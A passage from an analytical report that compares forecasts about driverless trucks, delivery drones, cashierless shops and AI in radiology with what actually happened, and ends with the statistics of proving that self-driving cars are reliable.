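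Mogg (2026) reported in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* that in October Aurora was still aiming for 200 trucks and had covered more than half a million driverless miles. A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's trucks had driven about as far in 17 months as one person does in five years. The target is feasible but tight. Aurora expected Roush, which fits its equipment to the trucks, to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October, enough for about 250 in the last quarter.

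Kodiak, Aurora's main American rival, was founded by Don Burnette, who had also co-founded Otto. The company started on interstates, then turned to a simpler setting, the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico, where its trucks haul the sand that drillers pump into wells. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported ten fully driverless Kodiak trucks there in the autumn of 2025, all with one customer. By June 2026 customers owned 35, according to Mogg, and the trucks had done more than 40,000 hours of paid driverless work. The argument was therefore right about the oilfield, which is much more like a mine than a motorway is.

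Kodiak has yet to run driverless trucks on the motorway. It began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in April 2026 with an observer in the cab. In early September, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that the company's safety case for long-haul driving (the structured evidence that a system is safe enough to run unsupervised) was 93 per cent complete. Three weeks later the trucks were completing the route without the observer taking control, and Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) gave the end of the year as the date for removing the observer. On 1 December, a month before that deadline, Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026) described the company as nearing its driverless highway debut.

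### What the motorway did not remove

A motorway has fewer kinds of situation than a street, but mistakes there do more harm, largely because vehicles need more distance to stop. After braking begins, a vehicle travelling at speed *v* and slowing at rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 65 miles an hour, or 29 metres a second, a loaded truck that slows by 4 metres per second every second needs about 105 metres. A car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 60 metres, or 9 metres at a city speed of 25 miles an hour. Each second of delay before braking adds 29 metres at motorway speed, so a truck's sensors must recognise a stalled car or a shredded tyre well over a hundred metres ahead, even in the dark.

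Stopping is also more of a problem for a truck on a motorway. A robotaxi that malfunctions or can't interpret a situation can usually stop where it is, delaying the traffic behind it. A stranded truck, Paxton notes, may block several lanes or hide the road from other drivers. American rules require a truck's driver to set warning triangles or flares on the road within ten minutes, but a driverless truck has nobody to do this. Aurora and Waymo asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Federal regulators refused in December 2024, and granted Aurora a temporary waiver only in October 2025. Few people who thought truck driving was mostly a matter of staying in a lane would have foreseen this obstacle.

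Driverless trucks also have to cope with the weather, even on motorways. Aurora reported that rain, fog, wind and other bad weather limited its driverless work in Texas roughly 40 per cent of the time in 2025. It says newer software can handle rain, fog and heavy wind.

California let companies carry passengers in driverless cars years before it let anyone test a heavy autonomous truck. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak got the first permits for such tests in August 2026, days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed.

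Waymo's robotaxis offer a useful comparison between streets and freeways. The company offered the public driverless trips on streets first, and took five more years to offer them on freeways across its main areas.

Wide use is further off still. Tractor-trailers cover roughly 190 billion miles a year in the United States, so wide use, at a tenth of that, would mean 19 billion. Aurora expects 200 trucks to earn revenue at a rate of about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each, which at $2 a mile implies 200,000 miles per truck. At that rate, 19 billion miles would take about 95,000 trucks. The routes that Aurora had opened or was about to open in February 2026 would give it a market of 3.6 billion miles a year, which is under 2 per cent of the national total even if it won all of that business. Aurora estimated that the market could grow to about 60 billion miles by 2028 if California were included.

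Companies have a good commercial reason to keep developing driverless trucks, because the trucks need no rest. The drive from Fort Worth to Phoenix is over 1,000 miles, further than the law lets one person drive without a long rest. But in 2025 Aurora took in $3 million in revenue and used $581 million in cash to run its operations.

### Drones

On 1 December 2013 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, showed the CBS programme *60 Minutes* a drone meant to deliver parcels within half an hour. It would carry up to five pounds, enough for 86 per cent of the items Amazon delivered. Bezos said deliveries could not start before 2015, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, would not have rules ready until then. He said, "Could it be four, five years? I think so." The longer estimate gives a deadline of December 2018.

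Amazon made its first drone delivery to a customer in December 2016, near Cambridge in England, two years earlier than Bezos had forecast. But the trial had only two customers, and Amazon later wound down its British drone operation. In June 2019 Jeff Wilke, who ran Amazon's consumer business, said that drones would be delivering to customers "within months". American customers got their first deliveries in December 2022, in Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas. Deliveries in the United States therefore began four years later than Bezos had forecast and about three years later than Wilke had.

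Google's drone project, now a sister company called Wing, did better. Its leader, David Vos, said in November 2015 that it aimed to have a commercial business running in 2017. Wing opened a public service in Canberra in April 2019 and one in Christiansburg, Virginia, that October. Zipline, a Californian start-up, planned to start flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in July 2016 and started that October. Rwanda's government was the customer and wanted the flights to happen. The hospitals were hard to reach by road and a late delivery of blood could be fatal, so nobody had to be persuaded that the drones were worth their noise and expense.

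Delivery drones were still subject to aviation law, and they shared the air with helicopters and light aircraft. Rules that the FAA issued in 2016 let companies fly small drones commercially, but only within the operator's sight. A delivery business needs to fly farther than that, so each company had to get an airline's certificate and then a series of exemptions. Wing got its certificate in April 2019 and Amazon in August 2020. The FAA did not propose a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight until August 2025. Bezos had foreseen that the timing would depend on regulation, but he underestimated how long it would take, and Amazon's aircraft were not ready either.

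Noise was another difficulty for drone delivery. In 2024 Amazon asked to raise its daily limit at College Station from 200 flights to 469. Residents complained about the noise, the mayor passed their objections on to the FAA, and Amazon later decided to leave the site. Delivery drones also have to avoid obstacles such as trees, wires and dogs when they descend. In October 2025 two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Arizona.

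Amazon's volume targets were much less accurate than its dates. It planned to make 10,000 drone deliveries in 2023 and had made about 100 by May. By the end of the decade, it aims to deliver 500 million parcels a year, or nearly 1.4 million a day. Zipline, the busiest of the three companies, took more than nine years to pass two million deliveries, in January 2026. Amazon would have to match that total every day and a half. Wing said in 2023 that its system would be able to handle millions of deliveries by mid-2024. It had made about 750,000 in all by early 2026, but this doesn't refute its forecast, which was about capability. Wing and Walmart plan to deliver from more than 270 sites in 2027.

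Even Amazon's 500 million would fall short of wide use, since Americans receive more than 20 billion parcels a year.

### Shops

The cashierless shop is the clearest test of the argument because Amazon needed no regulator's permission to open one, a mistake would cost it only a few dollars, and it controlled everything in the shop except the customers.

Amazon announced the first Amazon Go shop, in Seattle, in December 2016, and said it would open to the public in early 2017. Customers would scan a phone at the gate, pick things up and leave, and Amazon would work out the bill using cameras in the ceiling and weight sensors in the shelves. The shop opened in January 2018, about ten months late. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the system struggled when more than about 20 people were inside or when shoppers moved too quickly. The delay was short compared with those for driverless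 cars, so the argument looked sound at this stage.

In September 2018 Bloomberg reported that Amazon was considering a plan for up to 3,000 shops without cashiers by 2021. Amazon never announced this as a forecast. At the end of 2021 there were roughly two dozen Amazon Go shops, less than a hundredth of that number. Amazon had also put the system into some of its larger grocery shops, called Amazon Fresh, but these added little to the total.

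Cost was the main obstacle. Bloomberg reported that the hardware in the first shop cost more than $1 million. Staffing one till for 14 hours a day at $15 an hour costs about $77,000 a year, so $1 million would cover those wages for about thirteen years. The equipment got cheaper, but the shops still needed people to stock shelves, prepare food and check the age of anyone buying alcohol. Other retailers were installing self-checkout machines, which also reduce the need for cashiers but cost far less, because customers scan the items themselves.

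The system also relied on people. The Information, a technology news site, reported that in 2022 staff had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 50, and that more than 1,000 people in India checked and labelled video. Amazon disputed this, saying that most of the work was labelling examples to train the software and that people checked only a small minority of visits. The Information and Amazon may have been counting different things. But if The Information's figure is roughly right, Amazon had moved part of the cashier's job to another country, and the 2018 shop was closer to a supervised pilot than customers could tell.

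In 2024 Amazon began replacing the system in its American Fresh shops with trolleys that scan what customers put in them. In January 2026 it announced that it was closing all its remaining Go and Fresh shops in the United States. Amazon still licenses the technology to others, and early in 2026 the system was running in more than 300 places such as stadiums, airports and hospitals. In a stadium, thousands of people want a drink during the same fifteen minutes and many give up when they see the queue, so faster service brings in extra sales at high prices. A corner shop gains less from faster service in mid-afternoon, when it has no queue.

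### How much time a simple setting saved

| Who | When | What they claimed | Due | What existed then | Slip so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Bezos) | Dec 2013 | Parcels delivered by drone | Dec 2018 | Trials | 4 years for the US |
| Daimler | July 2014 | Truck that frees its driver on motorways | 2025 | Level 2 models | At least 1 year |
| Google (Vos) | Nov 2015 | Commercial drone delivery | 2017 | Trials in Australia | 16 months |
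| Zipline | Apr 2016 | Blood deliveries in Rwanda | July 2016 | Preparations | About 3 months |
| Amazon | Dec 2016 | Cashierless shop open to the public | Early 2017 | Shop open to staff only | About 10 months |
| Amazon (reported plan) | Sept 2018 | Up to 3,000 cashierless shops | 2021 | About two dozen Go shops | At least 5 years |
| Amazon (Wilke) | June 2019 | Drone deliveries "within months" | End of 2019 | Trials | 3 years |
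| Aurora | July 2021 | Driverless truck service | End of 2023 | Trucks with safety drivers | 16 months, or 31 with no observer |
| Amazon | 2022 | 500 million drone parcels a year | 2030 | Not yet due | – |
| Kodiak | Autumn 2025 | Driverless long-haul trucks | End of 2026 | Not yet due | – |
| Aurora | Feb 2026 | More than 200 driverless trucks | End of 2026 | Not yet due | – |

Most of the services in the table opened within about three years of the date their makers gave, while short-range company forecasts for driverless cars slipped by a median of at least four years. Simpler settings may explain the smaller slips, but the forecasts also had shorter horizons. Bezos allowed five years for drones, and the American service took nine. Vos allowed a little over two, and Wing took nearly three and a half. Aurora allowed about two and a half, but took just under four years to launch and five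 to run without an observer. These waits were between one and a half times and twice as long as forecast, about the same as for cars. Aurora also had the advantage of forecasting in 2021, just after the industry had seen the 2020 dates fail.

The order in which the services opened is a fairer test, because it doesn't depend on how ambitious anyone's forecasts were. Zipline started in 2016, Amazon Go in 2018 and Wing in 2019, all before Waymo removed the safety drivers from its public service in Phoenix in 2020. Driverless trucks began running on motorways in 2025. Simple settings therefore probably brought drones and cashierless shops to the public a few years sooner. Trucks saw no such gain from motorways, which were simple mainly because a truck would meet few things there.

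A simpler setting did very little to increase the scale of deployment. By the end of 2025, American robotaxis were making as many trips every four weeks as Zipline's drones had flown in the company's whole history. Robotaxis work in the most complicated of these settings, but each ride saves a driver's pay, and many people in a city want rides.

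## Radiology and the forecast that machines would replace its doctors

Radiology, the branch of medicine that interprets X-rays and other scans, looked like an even simpler setting for AI than a shop. The patient keeps still, the hospital chooses the machine and the angle, and the picture is digital from the start. Software that reads scans doesn't control a moving vehicle, and a doctor can check its answer before anyone acts on it. Hospitals also hold millions of old scans with doctors' written reports, which can be used to train neural networks.

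### Five years, perhaps ten

Geoffrey Hinton led the University of Toronto group whose network won ImageNet in 2012. In the autumn of 2016 he spoke at a conference in Toronto, which Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He said, "People should stop training radiologists now," because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic quotes him as adding that it "might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already". He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, and that nobody objected.

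Many retellings of Hinton's forecast leave out the upper end of his range, ten years. He meant to include it, since he repeated it in a magazine interview that a reader copied to a forum on AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. The fair deadline is therefore the end of that range, the autumn of 2026.

Hinton predicted that machines would read images better than radiologists do. His coyote comparison and his remark about having plenty of radiologists implied that hospitals would need fewer of them, and he advised people to stop training new ones. Gans argues that only the prediction about accuracy lay within Hinton's expertise, and that the advice depended on many things outside it.

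Others agreed with him. Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and health-policy commentator, said in 2017 that machine learning would soon put radiologists out of work, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*. The investor Vinod Khosla, who had made a similar case for years, told a Toronto audience in 2019 that "radiologists are toast". He forecast that any radiologist still practising in ten years would be "killing patients every day" (Dworetzky, 2019).

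On the other side, the radiologist Saurabh Jha and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in a medical journal in December 2016 that radiologists should become "information specialists" who manage what the software finds. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave the best-known reply, that "radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't". Gans and two fellow economists discussed Hinton's statement in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018) and expected people to keep choosing which images to take, guiding procedures with live images, interpreting the software's output, training it on new equipment and overruling it when they had information it lacked. They left open whether these people would be radiologists.

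### How well machines read scans

The accuracy claim came true almost immediately for single findings. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, CheXNet, a network released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. But a radiologist reading a chest X-ray also has to notice any other abnormalities.

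A much broader test came in September 2026, weeks before Hinton's ten years ran out. Alibaba's research academy and a hospital in Hangzhou published a model that checks for 146 conditions in 18 parts of the abdomen. They trained it on more than 400,000 CT scans (X-ray images built up in slices) and the accompanying reports, without anyone marking the images by hand, according to the abstract of *RADAR*. On nearly 40,000 real examinations, the model's average score was 0.913, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report. Given one patient with a condition and one without, the model would rank the one with the condition higher about 91 per cent of the time.

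The researchers then gave scans of 300 patients to the model and to 26 radiologists from 14 institutions. On average, the model did better than 23 of them. The other three, all senior, beat it narrowly. When the radiologists worked with the model, they caught about 10 per cent more disease and took 30.7 per cent less time per scan. This is strong evidence for abdominal CT, but a radiologist at work would also know the patient's symptoms, history and blood tests.

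General-purpose chatbots are further behind. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five chatbots on 50 hard cases, and radiologists beat all of them on every type of scan. Within months Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 57 per cent on the test, better than the trainees but well short of the radiologists' 83 per cent. The 2026 version has 200 cases and gives models credit for flagging uncertain answers. The Decoder reported that radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models scored 758. Since the radiologists got under half the points, the cases are clearly not typical of their daily work.

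The largest randomised test, the Swedish MASAI trial, had software and doctors work together. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. For half, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), which is normal practice in Europe. For the others, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening found 29 per cent more cancers in the software group, with 44 per cent less reading work.

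The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The software passed the test the researchers had set in advance, which was to rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher. But the interval includes 1, so the trial has not shown that the software reduces interval cancers, although the university's headline is "Fewer missed cancer cases".

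Screening caught 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the software group and 73.8 per cent in the other, with equally few false alarms. These percentages probably overstate the benefit. The software group had 82 interval cancers and the other had 93, so the total numbers of cancers were about 420 and 355, although random assignment should have made them similar. Some of the extra 65 or so were probably slow-growing cancers that a later screening would have found, or that would never have done any harm.

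At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, but two European licences allow software to report some scans without a radiologist. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, may do so for chest X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence. Oxipit said pilots covering more than 500,000 X-rays had shown 99 per cent sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara got the first such licence for breast screening. Its software may report clearly normal mammograms alone, while at least one radiologist still reads each of the rest.

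In a study of 460,000 women at 12 German centres, screening with Vara's software found more cancers. But Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, notes that the study tested a different mode from the one licensed. Vara says its licence was based on a monitoring system that returns a site to full human reading if the results drift. It also says that screening programmes will not adopt the new mode "tomorrow", so machine-only reading is permitted in breast screening but not yet routine.

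The verdict on accuracy therefore depends on how much of radiologists' work the claim covers. Machines beat radiologists at detecting some single findings within a year or two. They beat most radiologists at reading abdominal CT scans at about the end of the ten years, twice Hinton's first figure of five. They have not done so for everything radiologists read.

### Who uses the software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical devices in the United States, had 1,614 AI devices on its list as of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Of these, 76 per cent, or about 1,230, were for radiology. The list shows which devices companies are allowed to sell, and some may have very few customers. The trainee radiologist who wrote the *New Republic* article had one "rudimentary" AI package on the hospital workstation in 2024.

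Surveys of use tend to count radiologists, not departments. Roughly half of American radiologists now use AI in some capacity, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* describes them using it to decide which scans to read first, sharpen images and help summarise reports. Vara claims that more than 60 per cent of Germany's breast-screening programme runs on its software. Constantin found that the company's market-share figures differ between documents, but even a quarter of that share would exceed the one-tenth threshold for wide use. Software that helps radiologists is therefore probably in wide use in some countries, at least for some kinds of scan, but software that replaces their reading is not.

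### What happened to the jobs

*A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. In May 2026, 1,470 of the 7,469 job advertisements for radiologists had been open for more than 60 days. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article, reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before. It puts average pay that year at a slightly lower $520,000, 48 per cent above the 2015 level. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the decade, so the real increase was closer to a tenth.

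The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has adopted AI enthusiastically. One of its radiologists helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, reprinted from the *New York Times*. Yet Mayo had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 per cent more than in 2016. The national increase was much smaller, so some of Mayo's growth must reflect its success in attracting patients.

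The American College of Radiology's research institute projected in 2025 that the number of radiologists would grow from about 37,500 in 2023 to about 47,000 in 2055, an increase of 26 per cent, if training places stayed level. If places kept increasing, the growth would be about 40 per cent. The institute extended present trends in training and retirement, so its projection is little evidence of what better software might do.

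Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts Hinton's forecast with a shortage of about 600 staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the shortage is of technologists, who operate the scanners, and Hinton said nothing about them. It shows only that demand for scans is high.

Hinton never said how many radiologists hospitals would need, or by when. If his forecast about jobs had the same deadline as his forecast about accuracy, it has failed, and the number needed has risen.

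### Why better reading did not remove the job

A machine that automates one task replaces a worker only if nobody needs to employ a person for the remaining tasks. Much of the argument that machines would replace radiologists assumed that reading images was nearly all of a radiologist's job, and that a machine that could read some images well could soon read them all.

For most of the decade, a typical tool looked for a single finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a CT scan of the lungs. Mousa writes that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of tools, and ask each one the right question, to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Alibaba's researchers say that a model for one disease usually took two years to train. RADAR and Merlin, two general CT models, are serious answers to this problem. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments*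 (2026) describes Merlin. Both models appeared too late in the decade to have had much effect on hiring during it.

Tools can also do worse in a hospital that did not supply their training images, because its scanners, patients and practices differ. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points, according to the Slashdot summary. A tool that was right 95 times in 100 would then be right only 75 times, and the radiologist would have to check everything it reported.

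Radiologists spend about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, so even software that read scans perfectly would leave most of their work to them. They also oversee examinations, decide which kind of scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors, and teach. Some carry out procedures such as guiding a needle into a tumour.

It is also unclear who would be liable if software working alone missed a cancer. Gans adds that insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many more patients than one careless doctor could. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance schemes for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. As long as a doctor has to sign every report, faster software saves at most part of the reading time.

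Finally, hospitals ordered more scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. An ageing population, wider health insurance coverage, and AI tools that made scanning quicker and cheaper all contributed.

Total work can rise even when software makes reading faster. Suppose ten radiologists each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in all. Reading takes 36 per cent of that, or 144 hours, and everything else takes 256. Software then cuts the reading time per scan by 30 per cent, about what RADAR achieved in its test, which reduces reading to 101 hours. But the number of scans grows by 25 per cent, which raises reading to 126 hours. If the other work also grows by 25 per cent, it takes 320 hours. The total is then 446 hours, so the department needs an eleventh radiologist.

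If reading is a share *r* of the work, software saves a fraction *s* of reading time, and the number of scans grows by *g*, the total work is multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *rs*). With the numbers above, the multiplier is 1.25 × 0.892, or 1.115. Growth of just over 12 per cent in scans would offset the time saved.

The weakest assumption is that all the other work grows with the number of scans, since teaching mostly doesn't, although discussing results does. If half of the other work stayed fixed, the total workload would still rise by 3.5 per cent. If all of it stayed fixed, the total would fall by 4.5 per cent, and the department could manage with slightly fewer people. The rise in demand therefore did a lot to protect the job, and Hinton left it out of his statement.

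### Early or wrong?

Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023 he expected machines to match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, which moves the deadline to as late as 2038. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together, with the software making doctors "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy", as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises another interview, in which he said his five-year estimate had been too short by about a factor of three, which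 would move the date to 2031.

Hinton's revision matches what he said in 2016 about accuracy, but not the rest of what he said then. He compared radiologists themselves, rather than a method of reading scans, to the coyote, and his advice to stop training them makes sense only if their jobs are going to disappear. By 2025 his view was close to the one Langlotz had put forward in reply.

There is still a reasonable case that the jobs claim was merely early. General models are removing the need for a separate tool for each finding, and European regulators now let software report some normal scans on its own. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". If the law is the main obstacle, a legislature could remove it much faster than engineers could solve a technical problem.

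If software did all the reading in the ten-person department and no doctor had to check it, the 144 hours spent on reading would disappear. After 25 per cent growth in scans, the other work would take 320 hours, enough for eight radiologists. Losing two jobs in ten would be serious for the profession, but far short of the forecast that machines would replace radiologists. The loss would be larger if software also took over some of the other tasks, or if hospitals gave them to cheaper staff, a possibility the economists raised in *Prediction Machines*.

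| Who | When | What they claimed | Due | What existed then | Slip so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Autumn 2016 | Machines read scans better than radiologists | Autumn 2026 | Better than most on abdominal CT; not on all scans | None for abdominal CT; under a year for all scans, or 5 years from his first date |
| Hinton | Autumn 2016 | Fewer radiologists needed (implied) | Autumn 2026 | About 10% more in the US | Under a year, or 5 years from his first date |
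| Emanuel | 2017 | Radiologists soon out of work | No date | – | Cannot be scored |
| Khosla | 2019 | Radiologists who still practise will be killing patients | 2029 | Not yet due | – |
| Hinton | 2023 | Machines match radiologists | 2038 | Not yet due | – |

### Did the forecast put trainees off?

American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so if programmes had followed the advice to stop training them and taken no one after 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped in about 2022. Programmes train roughly 1,000 a year, so the country would now have about 5,000 fewer radiologists, more than an eighth of the workforce, during a shortage.

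No training system followed the advice, but some students may have. The *New Republic* author was in college in 2016 and knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions. In a study published in 2020, Sit and colleagues surveyed 484 British medical students, and 49 per cent said that AI made them less likely to consider radiology. Survey answers are weak evidence of what students will do years later. There is no sign that the forecast reduced the number of radiologists in training in the United States. Hospitals there decide how many places to offer, and the number reached a record in 2025. Radiology also remains one of the most competitive specialties, so if the forecast discouraged some students, other applicants probably took most of their places.

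A student who began medical school in the autumn of 2016 would need ten or eleven years to qualify in a branch of radiology: four years of medical school, one of general medicine, four of radiology and one or two of further specialisation. That student is entering the job market just as Hinton's ten years end, and employers are competing to hire radiologists. Whether radiology was a good choice also depends on the thirty years of work ahead, and the last ten years are much weaker evidence about those.

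Software could still damage training in a way that Hinton did not mention. Radiologists learn to recognise difficult cases by reading thousands of easy ones, which companies such as Vara and Oxipit want to have software read instead. Inexperienced radiologists are also more likely than experienced ones to accept a wrong answer from the software, according to the *New Republic* article. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Hospitals that let software clear normal scans may therefore have to give some of those scans to trainees for practice.

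## Why a good demonstration says little about reliability

A radiologist who signs every report can catch the software's occasional mistake. A robotaxi without a safety driver has nobody on board to do that, so a company can't remove the driver until dangerous mistakes are extremely rare. Many driverless-car forecasts went wrong because forecasters saw a demonstration car that drove well nearly all the time and concluded that it was nearly finished.

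In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel about a ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he concluded at the time that the technology "was very close". Google's project took about six more years to open a driverless service to the public, in the suburbs of one city.

A perfect drive is weak evidence of reliability because a mediocre car will usually complete one too. Otto's beer truck covered 120 miles of Colorado interstate in 2016. If a truck makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average, at random, its chance of covering 120 miles without one is e^(−0.12), or about 89 per cent. For a truck that makes one every 500,000 miles, the chance is 99.98 per cent. An observer who initially thought Otto's truck was equally likely to be either kind should raise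 the chance that it was the better kind from 50 to only 53 per cent after a trip without a dangerous mistake.

### The long tail

A car that fails once every 1,000 miles handles 99.9 per cent of its miles without trouble, and one that fails once every 500,000 miles handles 99.9998 per cent. The two figures differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the first car fails 500 times as often.

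The two cars differ mainly in how they handle the many kinds of rare situation. In October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged them along the road. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names this crash and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 as two that were enough to shut down whole programmes.

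Average performance improves before rare failures decline because engineers mostly fix problems they have seen. Common situations come up often as soon as testing starts, and fixing one of them prevents many failures. Suppose a fleet test-drives a million miles, and engineers fix each kind of situation as soon as a car has met it once, which is a generous assumption. A situation that arises every 10,000 miles will have come up about 100 times. But if there are also 1,000 kinds that each arise once in 10 million miles, the fleet will have met only about 95 of them, and the remaining 905 will together cause a failure about every 11,000 miles.

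After 10 million miles, about 370 kinds of situation still cause failures, and the cars fail once every 27,000 miles. Getting to one failure in 500,000 miles takes about 39 million miles of testing. Real roads also have situations much rarer than these.

The example is too pessimistic because it assumes that solving one situation doesn't help with any other. Google's cars had presumably never encountered a woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck before, yet slowing down was enough. Engineers can also invent rare situations in simulation. But *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) explains that such help has limits because neural networks can make unpredictable errors in situations that differ from their training examples. This is partly because they learn shortcuts, statistical patterns that give the right answer in training for the wrong reason. For instance, a car may have learned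 to recognise pedestrians mostly by their upright shape, a flaw that would stay hidden until the car encountered someone lying in the road.

### The statistics of rare failures

Suppose a car has driven *n* miles without a failure, and we want to know how high its failure rate could still be. If the true rate is λ per mile, the chance of driving that far without a failure is about e^(−λ*n*). By convention, we rule out any rate that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. The highest remaining rate satisfies e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ*n* = ln 20, or about 2.996. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. For Otto's 120 miles, the bound is one failure every 40 miles.

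*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to deaths. Its benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives *n* = 275 million miles, which a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover. Google then had 55 test cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years without a death. That record could rule out only death rates more than about 210 times the human one.

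The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume that the cars are involved in no deaths at all. One death, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The distance is longer still if the aim is to show that the cars are better than human drivers. Let *H* be the human death rate and suppose that the cars' true rate is lower by a fraction *A*. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, Kalra and Paddock's formula simplifies to

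*n* ≈ 6.2 × (1 − *A*) / (*A*² × *H*).

If the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles of driving to show this from deaths alone. It would take 215 billion miles if they are only 5 per cent safer, and about 1.1 billion if they are twice as safe. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so fewer miles are needed to compare injury rates. A fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches human drivers, and 161 million miles to show a 20 per cent improvement.

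Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe, as measured by deaths, by test-driving them before release. They recommended using other methods, such as simulation, and running pilot projects to learn more before wide use. Nobody, including forecasters, could therefore observe when a car became ready. Waymo drove just 74,000 miles in Phoenix with no human driver in 2020, the year it opened its service there, so its decision to launch must have rested on supervised tests, simulation and judgement.

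### How long the remaining improvement takes

A forecaster needs to know how fast a car's reliability is improving, as well as how reliable it is now and how reliable it has to be. If the car gets ten times more reliable every *τ* years, going from one failure every *a* miles to one every *b* miles takes *τ* × log₁₀(*b*/*a*) years.

A car that needs help every 1,000 miles has to improve 500-fold to reach one failure in 500,000 miles, which is close to the RAND report's figure of one reported crash every 526,000 miles. A 500-fold improvement is 2.7 tenfold gains. If each tenfold gain takes two years, the car will be ready in 5.4 years.

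| Years per tenfold gain | Years to reach one failure in 500,000 miles | Years to reach one in 5 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 14.8 |

Two people who watched the same car at the start of 2016 could therefore have disagreed by more than five years about its launch. Someone who expected a tenfold gain every year would have said 2018, and someone who expected one every three years would have said 2024. GM's Dan Ammann made his 2019 forecast conditional on the current rate of change, a condition that can shift a launch date by years.

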